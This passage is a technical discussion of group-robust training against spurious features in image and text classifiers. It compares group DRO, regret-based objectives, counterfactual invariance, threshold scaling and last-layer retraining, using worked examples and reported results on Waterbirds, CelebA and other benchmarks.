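Balancing the groups doesn't restore w = 0 either. Zhou, Ma and colleagues (2021), in *Examining and Combating Spurious Features under Distribution Shift*, point out that if the groups separate every spurious feature, some mixture of them is free of the spurious correlation, and group DRO's uncertainty set includes that mixture. In the example, this mixture has equal numbers from each group. But when the aligned images are harder, average accuracy on it peaks at w ≈ 0.10. At w = 0, more aligned images than conflicting ones lie close to the decision threshold, so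 a small positive weight corrects more errors than it introduces. Group reweighting and subsampling would therefore also lead to some reliance on the spurious feature here, though slightly less than group DRO.

### What the objective compares

The objective uses only the groups' losses, and a group can have a high loss for many reasons. *Minimax Regret Optimization for Robust Machine Learning under Distribution Shift* (Agarwal and Zhang, 2022) shows this with two sources of numbers. The first always produces 0.1, and the second produces 0 or 1 with equal probability. A learner must choose either 0.3 or 0.6 as its estimate for both sources, and its loss is the squared error.

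| Estimate | Error on the constant source | Error on the coin flips | Higher error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 0.04 | 0.29 | 0.29 |
| 0.6 | 0.25 | 0.26 | 0.26 |

DRO gives an estimate of 0.6, which reduces the error on the coin flips by 0.03 and increases the error on the constant source by 0.21. Most of the error on the coin flips is noise that no estimate could remove, but this noise still makes them the worst group under either estimate. For the same reason, the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023) describes equal losses in all groups as the ideal result of group DRO only if the labels are equally noisy in each group.

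Agarwal and Zhang propose to minimise the highest regret instead, meaning a group's loss minus the lowest loss that any available predictor could reach on that group. This picks 0.3. They also give an example in which DRO makes the arguably better choice, so regret isn't always preferable. Słowik and Bottou (2021), in *Algorithmic Bias and Data Bias*, recommend something similar, which is to subtract a constant r_g from each group's loss before taking the maximum:

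min_θ max_g (L_g(θ) − r_g).

They give the example of a group photographed with bad cameras. Its loss will always be high, so training without the constants would allow large drops in accuracy on other groups for small gains on this one.

These corrections wouldn't help much with Waterbirds, because every group there has only one label. A classifier that always answers "waterbird" has zero loss on waterbirds on land, for example. The lowest possible loss is therefore zero in each of the four groups, and minimising the highest regret is the same as ordinary group DRO. In the example with harder aligned images, the right constants would be the accuracies that the core feature achieves by itself, 69.1% or 84.1% depending on the group. If each group's accuracy were measured relative to its baseline, w = 0 would be optimal again, since any other weight would push one of the groups below that baseline.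 But to find these baselines, the developer would need a classifier that uses only the core feature, which is what the training was supposed to produce.

Słowik and Bottou also prove that, under weak conditions, any local optimum of the worst-group loss is a stationary point (where the gradient is zero, though not necessarily a minimum) of a weighted average of the group losses. For the harder aligned images, the weights are about 52% on the aligned groups and 48% on the conflicting ones. Group DRO can find these weights during training, but it provides no other information about which feature is spurious.

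If the groups don't include cases where the usual association fails, no choice of weights will help. Arjovsky, Bottou and colleagues (2019), in *Invariant Risk Minimization*, consider a quantity Y with a cause X₁ and an effect X₂:

Y = X₁ + noise of variance σ², X₂ = Y + noise of variance 1.

X₁ also has variance σ². Two training environments, with σ² = 10 and σ² = 20, serve as the groups. A linear predictor that minimises the higher of the two squared errors puts a weight of 0.95 on X₂ and 0.05 on X₁. Its worst error is 0.95, compared with 20 for a predictor that uses only X₁. X₂ follows Y equally closely in both environments, so the objective does not penalise relying on it in either one. If X₂ later stopped following Y and took the value one million, the predictions would be wrong by almost a million.

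### Counterfactual invariance and the worst-group optimum

Veitch and colleagues define zero reliance, which they call counterfactual invariance, in terms of a single input and edited versions of it, whereas the worst-group objective concerns averages over groups. They also work out when the counterfactually invariant predictor with the lowest training loss is the same as the predictor with the lowest worst-case loss. The possible cases are all the distributions in which the association between label and irrelevant factor may differ, while the causal relationships and the overall share of each label stay the same. Group DRO's uncertainty set is slightly larger, since the label shares can also change.

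The two predictors aren't the same in general, but they are if some conditions hold. For data in which the label affects the input, as the kind of bird affects the picture, the main ones are:

- The irrelevant factor doesn't affect the core feature, and the two are independent among examples with the same label.
- No part of the input depends on both the label and the irrelevant factor in a way that helps to predict the label.
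- Every value of the irrelevant factor occurs with more than one label.

The first example meets all three, and its worst-group optimum, w = 0, is counterfactually invariant.

A bird's reflection in a lake would violate the second condition. It shows the shape of the bird, so it is useful evidence wherever it appears, but it disappears if the background changes to a forest. A counterfactually invariant classifier has to ignore the reflection, but the worst-group optimum will use it if birds on water are the hardest to recognise. It isn't obvious that a developer should object to this reliance, and Veitch and colleagues leave the analyst to decide which dependencies count as spurious.

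The example with harder aligned images violates the first condition, because the core feature is weaker for birds in their usual habitat. If it is weaker because of the photographers' distance, w = 0 is still counterfactually invariant but is no longer the worst-group optimum. If it is weaker because of camouflage, even w = 0 isn't counterfactually invariant, since moving a bird to another background would make it easier or harder to see.

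The statistical test that follows from counterfactual invariance also gives the wrong result in this example. It requires the outputs for birds with the same label to have the same distribution on both backgrounds. The classifier with w = 0.125 passes even though it uses the background. Its total for waterbirds has a mean of 0.75 and the same variance on water and on land. At w = 0 the classifier ignores the background, but the means are 0.5 on water and 1 on land, so it fails. Enforcing the test here would make the classifier start using the spurious feature. Veitch and colleagues acknowledge that their method assumes the first condition, and they expect it to discard too much information when that condition fails.

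Passing the test does have a practical benefit. *DeconDTN-Toolkit* derives that if a predictor passes, its performance doesn't depend on how strongly the label and the irrelevant factor are associated. The classifier with w = 0.125 is 77.2% accurate whether 95% or 5% of the images are aligned, while the accuracy of the one with w = 0 varies between 69% and 84%. If only the groups' shares change, the classifier with w = 0.125 is more robust, even though it relies on the background.

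Other changes can reverse this. If the spurious feature became three times as strong, with means of 6 and −6, accuracy in the conflicting groups would fall to 59.8% at w = 0.125 and stay the same at w = 0. *Prediction-Intervention Games and Invariant Sets* (2026) considers a set of features whose values always imply the same probabilities for each label. It proves that the best predictor based on these features alone has the lowest worst-case loss over essentially all distributions that preserve those probabilities, however the other features behave. These distributions form a much wider family than the mixtures of training groups. In the first example, the core feature meets this condition as long as the labels stay equally common. It doesn't when the aligned images are harder, because a core value of 1 then means a 73% chance of a waterbird among the aligned images and 88% among the conflicting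 ones.

Training can also aim at counterfactual invariance directly. Veitch and colleagues add a penalty on the difference between the output distributions for different values of the irrelevant factor, and they tested it on text. In one experiment, they altered the words "the" and "a" in product reviews to carry a spurious signal about the rating, and trained BERT, a language model, to predict the rating. With the penalty, switching the signal changed as few as 1.4% of the predicted ratings. The right form of the penalty depends on the causal structure. When the label depends on the input, as with votes on whether a review is helpful, and a confounder causes the association, the distributions should match overall instead of separately for each label. On one set of natural reviews, the wrong form of the penalty made the model more sensitive to the irrelevant factor.

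### The cost of removing a spurious feature

In the two-feature example, ignoring the background lowers average accuracy because the core feature is noisy. *Removing Spurious Features can Hurt Accuracy and Affect Groups Disproportionately* (Khani and Liang, 2020) shows that accuracy can fall even if the core features determine the answer exactly, because of how the model extrapolates beyond its training data.

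The paper's simplest case has two core features, z₁ and z₂, and the correct output is y = 2z₁ + 2z₂. The spurious feature is s = z₁ + αz₂, so it adds no information to the core features. The only training example has z₁ = 1, z₂ = 0, s = 1 and y = 2. Many linear models fit this example, and the learner picks the one with the smallest sum of squared weights, which gradient descent also tends towards in such problems.

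Without s, the learner puts a weight of 2 on z₁ and none on z₂, because the example has no information about z₂. With s, it puts a weight of 1 on each of z₁ and s, because splitting the weight gives a smaller norm. The prediction is then z₁ + s = 2z₁ + αz₂. The true weight on z₂ is 2, so the model with s has the lower error when α is between 0 and 4. Removing s helps when α is below 0 or above 4, and doesn't change the error when α is exactly 0 or 4. Khani and Liang derive the exact condition for the general case and prove that it can't be checked from the relationship between s and y alone. Even if s and y are independent in both the training and the test data, removing s can raise or lower the error.

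Removing one spurious feature can also increase the weight on another. Suppose y = 2z₁ + 2z₂ + 2z₃, with two spurious features s₁ = z₁ − 3z₂ and s₂ = z₁ − 3z₃, and one training example in which z₁ = s₁ = s₂ = 1, z₂ = z₃ = 0 and y = 2. The learner puts a weight of 2/3 on each of z₁, s₁ and s₂. Removing s₂ raises the weight on s₁ to 1, which moves the model's implied weight on z₂ from −2 to −3, further from the true value of 2.

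Khani and Liang found similar effects in small neural networks. One network learned from 1,000 labelled CelebA photographs to tell whether a celebrity was wearing lipstick. The spurious feature, given to the network as an extra input, was whether the person was wearing earrings. The table compares networks trained with and without this input.

| Group | Share of images | With earrings input | Without |
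|---|---|---|---|
| Neither lipstick nor earrings | 52.0% | 85.4% | 82.0% |
| Only earrings | 3.4% | 33.3% | 59.1% |
| Only lipstick | 28.8% | 79.6% | 85.2% |
| Both | 15.8% | 95.0% | 84.1% |
| All images | 100% | 83.5% | 82.5% |

Average accuracy fell by one point while worst-group accuracy rose by 26 points, a good trade for someone who cares about the worst group. By construction, the second network did not rely on the extra input. When the researchers set that input to whichever value was worse for each image, the first network's accuracy dropped to 66.7%. The second network may still have used the earrings, though, since they were visible in the photographs.

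The evidence for increased dependence on other features is weaker. When the researchers removed hair colour as a second spurious input, the gap between ordinary accuracy and accuracy under the earrings value that gave the worse result grew only from 15.4 to 16.8 points.

In another experiment, on pairs of handwritten digits, removing the spurious input reduced accuracy less as the training set grew. Unlabelled images can also limit the drop in accuracy. Khani and Liang used the network with the earrings input to label 50,000 further photographs, then trained a network without that input on these labels and the original ones. The second network reached 83.2% accuracy on average and 58.7% on people wearing only earrings, recovering most of the lost average accuracy while keeping nearly all of the gain in the worst group.

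## Can worst-group accuracy rise while reliance stays the same?

Worst-group accuracy can rise without any change in reliance, because it depends on the classifier's decision threshold as well as its scores. Suppose a classifier scores CelebA faces by the log-odds of "blond", ln(p/(1 − p)), where p is the probability it assigns to that label, and answers "blond" if the score is above zero. In the invented example below, blond hair raises the average score by 3.5, and being a woman raises it by 2. Scores within each group have a standard deviation of 1.

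| Group | Average score | Accuracy | Average score after adding 1 | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blond woman | 1.5 | 93.3% | 2.5 | 99.4% |
| Blond man | −0.5 | 30.9% | 0.5 | 69.1% |
| Non-blond woman | −2 | 97.7% | −1 | 84.1% |
| Non-blond man | −4 | >99.9% | −3 | 99.9% |

Adding 1 to every score puts all four averages on the right side of zero. Worst-group accuracy rises from 31% to 69%, while average accuracy, with CelebA's group shares, falls from 97.5% to 92.6%. Someone who saw only the accuracies might think that robust training had worked. But a woman still scores 2 higher than a man with the same hair. (In probabilities, the gap between blond women and blond men with average scores shrinks from 0.44 to 0.30, but the gap between non-blond women and men grows from 0.10 to 0.22. Log-odds are easier to interpret here because adding a constant can't change the differences between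 them.)

Reliance does limit how much worst-group accuracy can rise this way. The best constant in the example is 1.25, which gives a worst-group accuracy of 77%. If gender had no effect on the score and hair had the same effect as before, the best constant would give 96%.

### Scaling the scores of an ordinary network

Seo and Han (2024), in *Re-evaluating Group Robustness via Adaptive Class-Specific Scaling*, tried this on real networks. They multiplied each label's score by its own constant and chose the label with the highest result. With two labels, multiplying the probability of "blond" by s adds ln s to the log-odds, so adding 1 is the same as multiplying by about 2.72. They searched for the constants that gave the best worst-group accuracy on validation images with group labels, then applied them to the test images without changing the network.

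On CelebA, this raised the worst-group accuracy of an ERM network from 34.5% to 82.8%, while average accuracy fell from 95.5% to about 92%. The effect of gender on the log-odds was exactly the same before and after, so none of the 48-point gain came from lower reliance. On Waterbirds, worst-group accuracy rose only from 76.3% to 81.6%.

In CelebA, blond hair is the rarer label for both genders, whereas in Waterbirds, as Idrissi and colleagues note, the more common label depends on the background. The table shows the log-odds of the label given only the spurious feature, calculated from the training counts. If the evidence from the hair or the bird is independent of the spurious feature among images with the same label, the best classifier for the training data adds that evidence to these log-odds.

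| Spurious feature | Share with the label | Starting log-odds | After the best single constant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Woman (label: blond) | 24.2% | −1.14 | 1.37 |
| Man (label: blond) | 2.0% | −3.88 | −1.37 |
| Water (label: waterbird) | 85.2% | 1.75 | 2.94 |
| Land (label: waterbird) | 1.6% | −4.13 | −2.94 |

The best constant is the one that brings the two starting values equally close to zero. In CelebA, both values are negative, so a classifier trained on these data will tend to miss blond people of either gender. A constant of about 2.5 corrects much of this. In Waterbirds, a positive constant makes waterbirds on land easier to classify but landbirds on water harder. Even the best constant leaves both conflicting groups with a starting value of 2.94 in favour of the wrong label, compared with 1.37 in CelebA. Real networks won't follow this calculation exactly, but it fits the difference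 in Seo and Han's results.

### Different constants for different images

Seo and Han got much better results on Waterbirds when they let the constants vary between images. They grouped the validation images into 20 clusters by the network's internal representations, chose separate constants for each cluster, and gave each test image the constants of its nearest cluster. This raised the ERM network's worst-group accuracy to 89.3% on Waterbirds and 87.2% on CelebA.

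Cluster-wise scaling can change reliance, even though the network's weights stay the same. If some clusters contain mostly land backgrounds and others mostly water, the constant added to the score depends on the background and can offset the background's effect. In the CelebA example, if the clusters separated men from women, adding 0.25 to women's scores and 2.25 to men's would give an average of 1.75 for blond people of either gender and −1.75 for everyone else. Worst-group accuracy would be 96%, and changing only the gender in an image would no longer change the final score, as long as the image also moved to the other cluster.

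The corrected system has to recognise the spurious feature to cancel it. Seo and Han also tested a version that does this explicitly: a second network predicts the gender or background, and each predicted value has its own constant. Its worst-group accuracy was about 88.5% on CelebA and 89.3% on Waterbirds, slightly above the 88.4% and 88.0% of their group DRO networks. When the second network had group labels for only 0.1% of the CelebA training images, worst-group accuracy was still 88.4%. *Overparameterisation and worst-case generalisation* (Menon, Rawat and Kumar, 2021) had also found that ERM scores were consistently shifted between groups, and that separate thresholds could compete with changes to training.

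Thresholds matter even more for classifiers that return a set of labels instead of one. In conformal prediction, a developer uses held-out images to set a threshold so that the sets contain the right label at a chosen rate, such as 90%. In *Calibration Beats Robust Training for Worst-Group Coverage*, Octadion, Yudistira and Nakashima (2026) found that with one threshold for all groups, an ordinary model's sets contained the right label for 89% of test images but only 51% of waterbirds on land. That group made up 2.5% of the images used to set the threshold, so it had little effect on the overall rate.

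Using a separate threshold for each group raised the rate for waterbirds on land to about 85% without retraining. Across datasets and backbone networks, the worst group's rate varied between training methods by up to 36 percentage points with a shared threshold, but by at most 2.4 points with separate ones. Separate thresholds guarantee the chosen rate, on average over the held-out images used, for any classifier's scores, even if the classifier looks only at the background. A poor classifier needs larger sets to reach that rate, and a set that contains both "waterbird" and "landbird" is always right but gives the user no information. Robust training did tend to reduce set size, as the best robust method gave the worst group smaller sets than ERM in five of the six settings where Octadion and colleagues could compare them.

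### Group DRO after scaling

Seo and Han suggest that existing training methods may mainly adjust predictions, as their scaling does, without removing the spurious feature from the representation. Their own results show that a single shift of the threshold can't account for everything group DRO does. To compare methods, they trace how average and worst-group accuracy change together as the constants vary, and summarise the curve in a number they call robust coverage:

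(1/D) Σ_d max_s { W(s) : A(s) ≥ d/D }.

Here W(s) and A(s) are the worst-group and average accuracy with constants s, and D is 1,000. The formula takes the highest worst-group accuracy that scaling can reach at each minimum level of average accuracy, then averages these values. For example, if scaling could reach 90% worst-group accuracy at every level up to 90% average accuracy, but could not raise average accuracy above 90%, robust coverage would be 0.9 × 0.9 = 81%.

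In the table, class reweighting means giving each label the same total weight in training. "Scaled" means with the constants chosen for worst-group accuracy.

| Method | CelebA worst group | Scaled | Robust coverage | Waterbirds worst group | Scaled | Robust coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 34.5% | 82.8% | 83.0% | 76.3% | 81.6% | 76.1% |
| Class reweighting | 70.6% | 82.7% | 82.9% | 76.1% | 79.4% | 73.6% |
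| Group reweighting | 88.6% | 90.0% | 86.9% | 86.1% | 89.3% | 83.7% |
| Group DRO | 88.4% | 89.7% | 87.3% | 88.0% | 89.1% | 83.4% |

Scaling reduces group DRO's lead over ERM in worst-group accuracy from 54 points to about 7 on CelebA, and from 12 points to about 7 on Waterbirds. Most of its advantage on CelebA therefore disappears once ERM gets a better threshold, but more than half of its advantage on Waterbirds remains. Group DRO also has higher robust coverage than ERM on both datasets, so it offers a better trade-off between average and worst-group accuracy. JTT does less well. On CelebA, scaling raises its worst-group accuracy from 75.1% to 82.9%, almost the same as scaled ERM's, and its robust coverage of 77.3% is lower than ERM's.

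Group DRO's remaining lead could come from lower reliance or from better recognition of the core feature. Suppose that in the first example, training reduced the standard deviation of scores within each group from 1 to 0.75 without changing the averages. With the best constant, worst-group accuracy would rise from 77% to 84%. Robust coverage would also rise, but gender would still change the score by 2.

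### How much does class balancing explain?

Class balancing resembles a change of threshold, and it needs no labels for the spurious feature. In CelebA, it gives each blond face 5.7 times the weight of each non-blond face. This adds ln 5.7 ≈ 1.74 to the starting values for both women and men, so the difference between the two stays at 2.73. The share of men among blond faces also stays at 6%. Balancing therefore does not make gender less useful for predicting hair colour, and in one respect it makes gender more useful. A classifier that used only gender would now be right for 71% of the weighted data, compared with 50% for one that always gave the same answer. In the original data, a classifier that used only gender could do no better than one that always gave the same answer.

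In Seo and Han's experiments, class reweighting doubled worst-group accuracy on CelebA and made no difference on Waterbirds. After scaling, it was no better than ERM on either dataset. Seo and Han conclude from their CelebA curves that class reweighting only selects one point on the trade-off that ERM already offers. The gains were smaller in Idrissi and colleagues' comparison with well-tuned ERM. On CelebA, class reweighting reached 82.9%, about 3 points above ERM and 4 below group DRO. On Waterbirds, it reached 86.1%, within a point of both. Several of these differences are no larger than the variation between runs.

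Balance also explains an earlier finding that retraining only the last layer could improve worst-group accuracy even when the held-out images were as imbalanced as the training set. In *On the Unreasonable Effectiveness of Last-layer Retraining*, Hill, LaBonte and colleagues (2025) varied the ratio of rare to common groups from 0.05 to 1 in both sets of images, while keeping the labels balanced and the number of images fixed. Retraining gave significant gains only when the held-out set had better group balance than the training set. They had first suspected that new images led to a better decision boundary, but their experiments didn't support this.

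Hill and colleagues trace the earlier gains to two causes. On Waterbirds, the earlier researchers had retrained on validation images, in which the groups are better balanced. On CelebA, they had started from a network that an unsuitable form of class balancing had made worse. Duplicating or upweighting blond faces can reduce worst-group accuracy on CelebA, as can discarding landbirds on Waterbirds. The CelebA finding seems to conflict with Idrissi and colleagues' good results from class reweighting on that dataset, but they kept the best epoch of each training run, which may have avoided the problem.

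Balancing groups, unlike balancing labels, weakens the association between the label and the spurious feature, so a network trained on group-balanced data gains less from relying on that feature. Improvements in worst-group accuracy are therefore more likely to involve reduced reliance when they come from group balancing than from class balancing, although accuracy alone can't confirm this.

### Do the benchmarks agree?

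If worst-group accuracy can improve for several reasons, a method that does well on one dataset may do badly on another. In *Reassessing the Validity of Spurious Correlations Benchmarks*, Bell, Bouchacourt and Sagun (2024) looked at published results and found that DFR, the best method on Waterbirds, was the second worst on NICO++, a dataset of objects, plants and animals in settings such as grass and rock. Across methods, worst-group accuracies on the two datasets were negatively correlated. The standard deviation between methods was about 6 points on both datasets, so the methods weren't all bunched near a ceiling on either.

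Bell and colleagues propose three tests that a useful benchmark should pass:

- **ERM failure.** Ordinary training should produce clearly different accuracies in different groups.
- **Discriminative power.** Different methods should reach different worst-group accuracies.
- **Convergent validity.** The benchmark should agree more closely with benchmarks whose difficulty comes from spurious correlation to a similar degree than with others.

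For the third test, they measure how much of a task's difficulty comes from the spurious correlation with a Bayes factor, which compares how well two models explain the same data:

K = log [ P(Y | X, M_RW) / P(Y | X, M_ERM) ].

X and Y are the images and labels of the worst test group, M_ERM is an ordinary network, and M_RW is the same kind of network trained with group reweighting. K is positive if reweighting raises the probability that the network assigns to the correct labels in that group. As intended, K rose when the researchers strengthened the correlation in Waterbirds and fell when they covered the backgrounds with noise. Group DRO gave almost the same values of K as reweighting.

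Waterbirds (K = 1.32) and CelebA (K = 2.39) both passed all three tests. ImageNetBG, which tests the effect of backgrounds on object recognition, failed all three. Its group accuracies under ERM had a standard deviation of 0.65 points, compared with 12.65 for Waterbirds. MultiNLI, a text dataset, passed the first two tests but failed the third. For NICO++, K was −0.47, so reweighting made the right labels less probable. Spurious correlation probably isn't the main difficulty in NICO++, which may be why a method that does well on Waterbirds does badly on it.

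K can also be positive when reliance hasn't changed. In the first example, adding 1 to the scores raises the probability of the right label for an average blond man from 0.38 to 0.62. If the scores before and after came from the ERM and reweighted networks, K for that face would be 0.5, even though gender affects both networks' scores equally. This may partly explain why K is higher for CelebA than for Waterbirds, where the background predicts the label much better than gender does in CelebA. The other two tests also use only accuracy, so a benchmark can pass all three even if a method can score higher on it by changing only the threshold.

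Bell and colleagues recommend that developers with a new dataset choose the method that does best on the valid benchmark whose K is closest to their dataset's. This gave better results than choosing by average performance on five of the eight datasets they tried, though often by only a point or two. They also argue that nobody should use CelebA as a benchmark, because its binary gender labels, assigned by annotators, could reinforce harmful views about gender.

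Later work has found that some benchmarks can't reveal reliance. On many datasets that test classifiers on images from a new source, ERM often does best, and networks that are more accurate on familiar images are also more accurate on new ones. Salaudeen, Chiou and colleagues (2025), in *Are Domain Generalization Benchmarks with Accuracy on the Line Misspecified?*, attribute this pattern to test sets in which the spurious correlation doesn't change in a way that hurts classifiers relying on it. Their audit found the pattern in most of the leading datasets. Waterbirds, however, does break the association between bird and background in its test set. Salaudeen, Zhang and colleagues (2025) show in *Aggregation Hides Out-of-Distribution Generalization Failures from Spurious Correlations* that pooling different kinds of test images can also produce the pattern.

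Results also depend on which images the rare group contains. Jo and colleagues found that PDE, a competing method, had slightly higher worst-group accuracy than theirs on a standard dataset, but its accuracy fell by about 34.7% when the make-up of the rare group changed. Newer benchmarks give researchers more control over such changes. For *Spawrious*, Lynch and colleagues (2025) used an image generator to produce about 152,000 realistic images with chosen combinations of label and background, including cases where several labels share several backgrounds. The leading group-robust methods performed poorly on it.

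## Do these methods change what a network represents or only how it weighs it?

On the standard benchmarks, group-robust training seems to raise worst-group accuracy mainly by changing how the last layer weighs the network's representation. The representation supports nearly the same accuracy after ERM as after group DRO. The evidence comes mostly from networks pretrained on a large photo collection, and it is weaker for networks trained from random weights.

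Kirichenko and colleagues found an early sign of this when they trained ERM networks on several versions of Waterbirds and tested each one on the usual images and on birds against a plain grey background.

| Training images | Worst group, usual images | Worst group, grey backgrounds |
|---|---|---|
| Background matches bird in 50% | 91.9% | 94.7% |
| Background matches bird in 95% | 73.8% | 93.7% |
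| Background matches bird in 100% | 38.4% | 94.0% |
| Grey backgrounds only | 75.2% | 95.5% |

When every bird in the training images appeared on its matching background, the bird was no more useful than the background for predicting the label, and the network did very badly on images where the two conflicted. But it could still recognise the birds when the background was removed. Kirichenko and colleagues also found that a network's scores on Waterbirds are close to the sum of its scores for the bird alone and for the background alone. Giving the background less weight in that sum should therefore help. To do this, DFR retrains the last layer.

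The bottom row shows that backgrounds can lower accuracy even without a spurious correlation in training. The network trained on grey backgrounds could not have learned an association between bird and background, yet it did about as badly on the usual images as the network trained with a 95% match.

### Giving every network a new last layer

Izmailov and colleagues used DFR to test whether group-robust methods produce better representations. They trained networks with ERM, group reweighting and group DRO, then replaced each network's last layer with a new one trained on group-balanced validation images. Since every network got its new last layer in the same way, any large remaining difference in accuracy would have to come from the representations. The table gives worst-group accuracy before and after this step. "Early stopping" means keeping the version of the network that did best on the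 worst group of validation images.

| Training | Waterbirds, before | Waterbirds, after | CelebA, before | CelebA, after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 68.8% | 91.1% | 44.0% | 89.4% |
| Group reweighting | 67.7% | 91.3% | 49.1% | 85.4% |
| Group reweighting, early stopping | 77.4% | 90.7% | 83.7% | 89.8% |
| Group DRO | 68.5% | 88.2% | 66.3% | 90.4% |
| Group DRO, early stopping | 90.6% | 90.0% | 90.6% | 91.1% |

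Before retraining, group DRO with early stopping was 22 points ahead of ERM on Waterbirds and 47 points ahead on CelebA. Afterwards, ERM was a point ahead on Waterbirds, and group DRO was less than two points ahead on CelebA. The researchers repeated the comparison on satellite images, chest X-rays and two text datasets. For the X-rays, they left out the methods that need group labels. No method beat ERM by more than one or two points after retraining.

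If group DRO had learned a much better representation of the bird or the hair, it should have kept its lead. Retraining also did not improve the best group DRO networks, except on the satellite images, where the validation images were more recent than the training images. This suggests that group DRO had already found a nearly optimal last layer for its representation.

The results without early stopping fit this explanation too. By the end of training on Waterbirds, group DRO's worst-group accuracy had fallen to ERM's level, but retraining the last layer brought it back to 88.2%, so the network had kept most of what it had learned about birds. Group DRO also needs a strong ℓ2 penalty, and this penalty too seems to act largely through the last layer. Among ERM networks on CelebA, the one trained without a penalty had the lowest worst-group accuracy before retraining, about 5 points below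 the best, and the highest afterwards.

Hill and colleagues reached a similar result by varying the balance between groups. On Waterbirds, the worst-group accuracy from retraining only the last layer correlated closely (r > 0.9) with that from training the whole network on data with the same group balance. They had expected ERM to pull the representations of all training images with the same label towards a single point, whose position the aligned images would mostly determine. This hadn't happened even after more than three times the usual number of training steps, so such a collapse can't explain why retraining the last layer helps.

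These experiments give ERM and group DRO networks the same good last layer. In *BiasFlow*, Deng, Lin and Yang (2026) instead trained a new last layer on the original, imbalanced CelebA training images, keeping the rest of each ResNet-18 (a fairly small image network) frozen. The group DRO network's worst-group accuracy fell from 86.3% to 40.7%, almost the same as the 40.0% for an ERM network treated in the same way. When they trained the new last layer on balanced validation images, all the networks they tested reached about 79–84%, whichever method had trained the rest of the network. For the group DRO network, this was around 40 points higher than with the imbalanced images.

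Part of that drop may come from the decision threshold, because a last layer trained on the imbalanced images will tend to miss blond people of either gender. The 40.7% therefore doesn't measure how much the new last layer relies on gender. As Deng and colleagues point out, it also doesn't show that the original last layer relied on gender at all.

Group DRO's improvement also disappears if ordinary training resumes. After 30 more epochs of ERM on the imbalanced images, this time with the whole network trainable, the group DRO network's worst-group accuracy was 42.6%. Anyone who fine-tunes a group-robust network on similar data would need to keep using a group-robust method.

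### How much comes from pretraining

Most networks in these comparisons started with weights learned on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs. Izmailov and colleagues tested how much this pretraining contributes by training a new last layer on the balanced validation images without first fine-tuning the network on Waterbirds. A ResNet-50, the network that most papers use for this dataset, reached a worst-group accuracy of 88.2% this way, compared with 92.9% when it was fine-tuned first. With ConvNext Large, a bigger and newer network pretrained on a larger version of ImageNet, the figures were 94.0% without fine-tuning and 94.3% with it. The larger ImageNet includes many of the Waterbirds species as labels.

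On Waterbirds, every training method starts from a representation that already separates waterbirds from landbirds quite well, so ERM and group DRO would probably reach similar accuracies after last-layer retraining even if one were much better at learning new features. Izmailov and colleagues conclude that Waterbirds shouldn't be the main test of feature learning. CelebA is a better test, since training on it improved the representation of every network they tried, but pretraining accounts for much of the accuracy there too. The largest ConvNext reached 88.3% with only its last layer trained on CelebA, compared with 92.2% for the best network whose earlier layers were also trained on it.

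The network and its pretraining mattered more than the training objective. After ERM and a new last layer, the best ConvNext reached 97.2% on Waterbirds, 6 points above the ResNet-50 in the first comparison. Across 78 combinations of architecture and pretraining, worst-group accuracy after retraining rose roughly in line with average accuracy on data like the training set. Before retraining, the relationship was less regular. On CelebA, for example, the best worst-group accuracy was 51%, from a ResNet-101 with a lower average accuracy than the largest ConvNext. A ConvNext, which is a convolutional network, also reached 88.9% on Waterbirds, close to the best vision transformer result (89.3%) from earlier work that had suggested transformers are more robust than convolutional networks.

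ERM can also learn core features without pretraining. Kirichenko and colleagues trained small networks from random weights on Dominoes, a dataset of two-part images with a handwritten 0 or 1 on top (the spurious feature) and a harder image below (the core feature). When the digit matched the label in 95% or 99% of the training images, a linear classifier could decode the core feature from the representation almost as well as possible. When it matched in every training image, the networks misclassified every image in the worst group. A linear classifier could still decode the core feature if the lower half showed another digit or a piece of clothing, but not if it showed a photograph of a car or truck, which is much harder to recognise than a 0 or 1.

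If a network has not been pretrained, training all of it for robustness can do better than DFR. *Deep Attention Reweighting* (Chew and Wang, 2026) compared the two using a ResNet-18 that started from random weights. The table gives accuracy on the conflicting groups.

| Dataset | ERM | DFR | Group DRO |
|---|---|---|---|
| Dominoes | 67.5% | 75.6% | 78.9% |
| Waterbirds | 67.4% | 73.3% | 76.7% |
| SpuCo Animals | 39.8% | 63.2% | 65.3% |
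| Spawrious | 89.2% | 94.6% | 95.0% |
| CelebA | 90.8% | 96.2% | 95.0% |
| UrbanCars | 73.0% | 87.1% | 82.2% |

Group DRO was ahead on four of the six datasets, though on Spawrious the difference was smaller than the variation between runs. Delzer and Bender also found that, on small datasets, group DRO usually corrected classifiers more strongly than DFR did. The likely reason is that an ERM network trained from scratch on a few thousand images hasn't learned the core feature well enough for a new last layer to use. But Chew and Wang didn't retrain the last layers of their group DRO networks as well, so we can't tell from their results how much of group DRO's lead comes from the representation.

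### Does the spurious feature disappear from the representation?

Two networks can represent the bird equally well but differ in how much of the background they represent, so Izmailov and colleagues also trained linear classifiers to identify the spurious feature from networks' representations before and after the networks were fine-tuned with ERM. On Waterbirds, fine-tuning had no consistent effect on how decodable the background was. On CelebA, gender became less decodable in many networks. On MultiNLI, a text dataset in which words such as "never" are the spurious feature, the presence of these words became more decodable in all four language models they tested.

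The CelebA result is surprising because ERM on these images rewards the use of gender. But the result doesn't mean the networks stopped using gender. None of the 78 networks exceeded 51% worst-group accuracy before retraining, so the last layer may still have given a lot of weight to the gender information that remained.

Deng and colleagues measured the effect of group DRO on decodability. They also tried adding a penalty that changes the representation directly:

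(1/C) Σ_y ‖μ(y, man) − μ(y, woman)‖² / d.

μ(y, man) is the average representation of men with hair colour y, C is the number of labels, and d is the number of values in the representation. The penalty is zero if, for each hair colour, men and women have the same average representation. The table shows worst-group accuracy with the network's own last layer and with a new last layer trained on imbalanced images. It also shows how often a linear classifier could identify gender from the representation.

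| Training | Own last layer | New last layer | Gender identified |
|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 43.9% | 40.0% | 93.2% |
| ERM with penalty | 54.6% | 44.6% | 80.0% |
| Group DRO | 86.3% | 40.7% | 92.5% |
| Group DRO with penalty | 88.0% | 64.1% | 72.2% |

Decodability is a poor guide to worst-group accuracy. Group DRO nearly doubled worst-group accuracy but left gender almost as decodable as before. Adding the penalty to ERM removed much more of the gender information, but worst-group accuracy stayed over 30 points below group DRO's.

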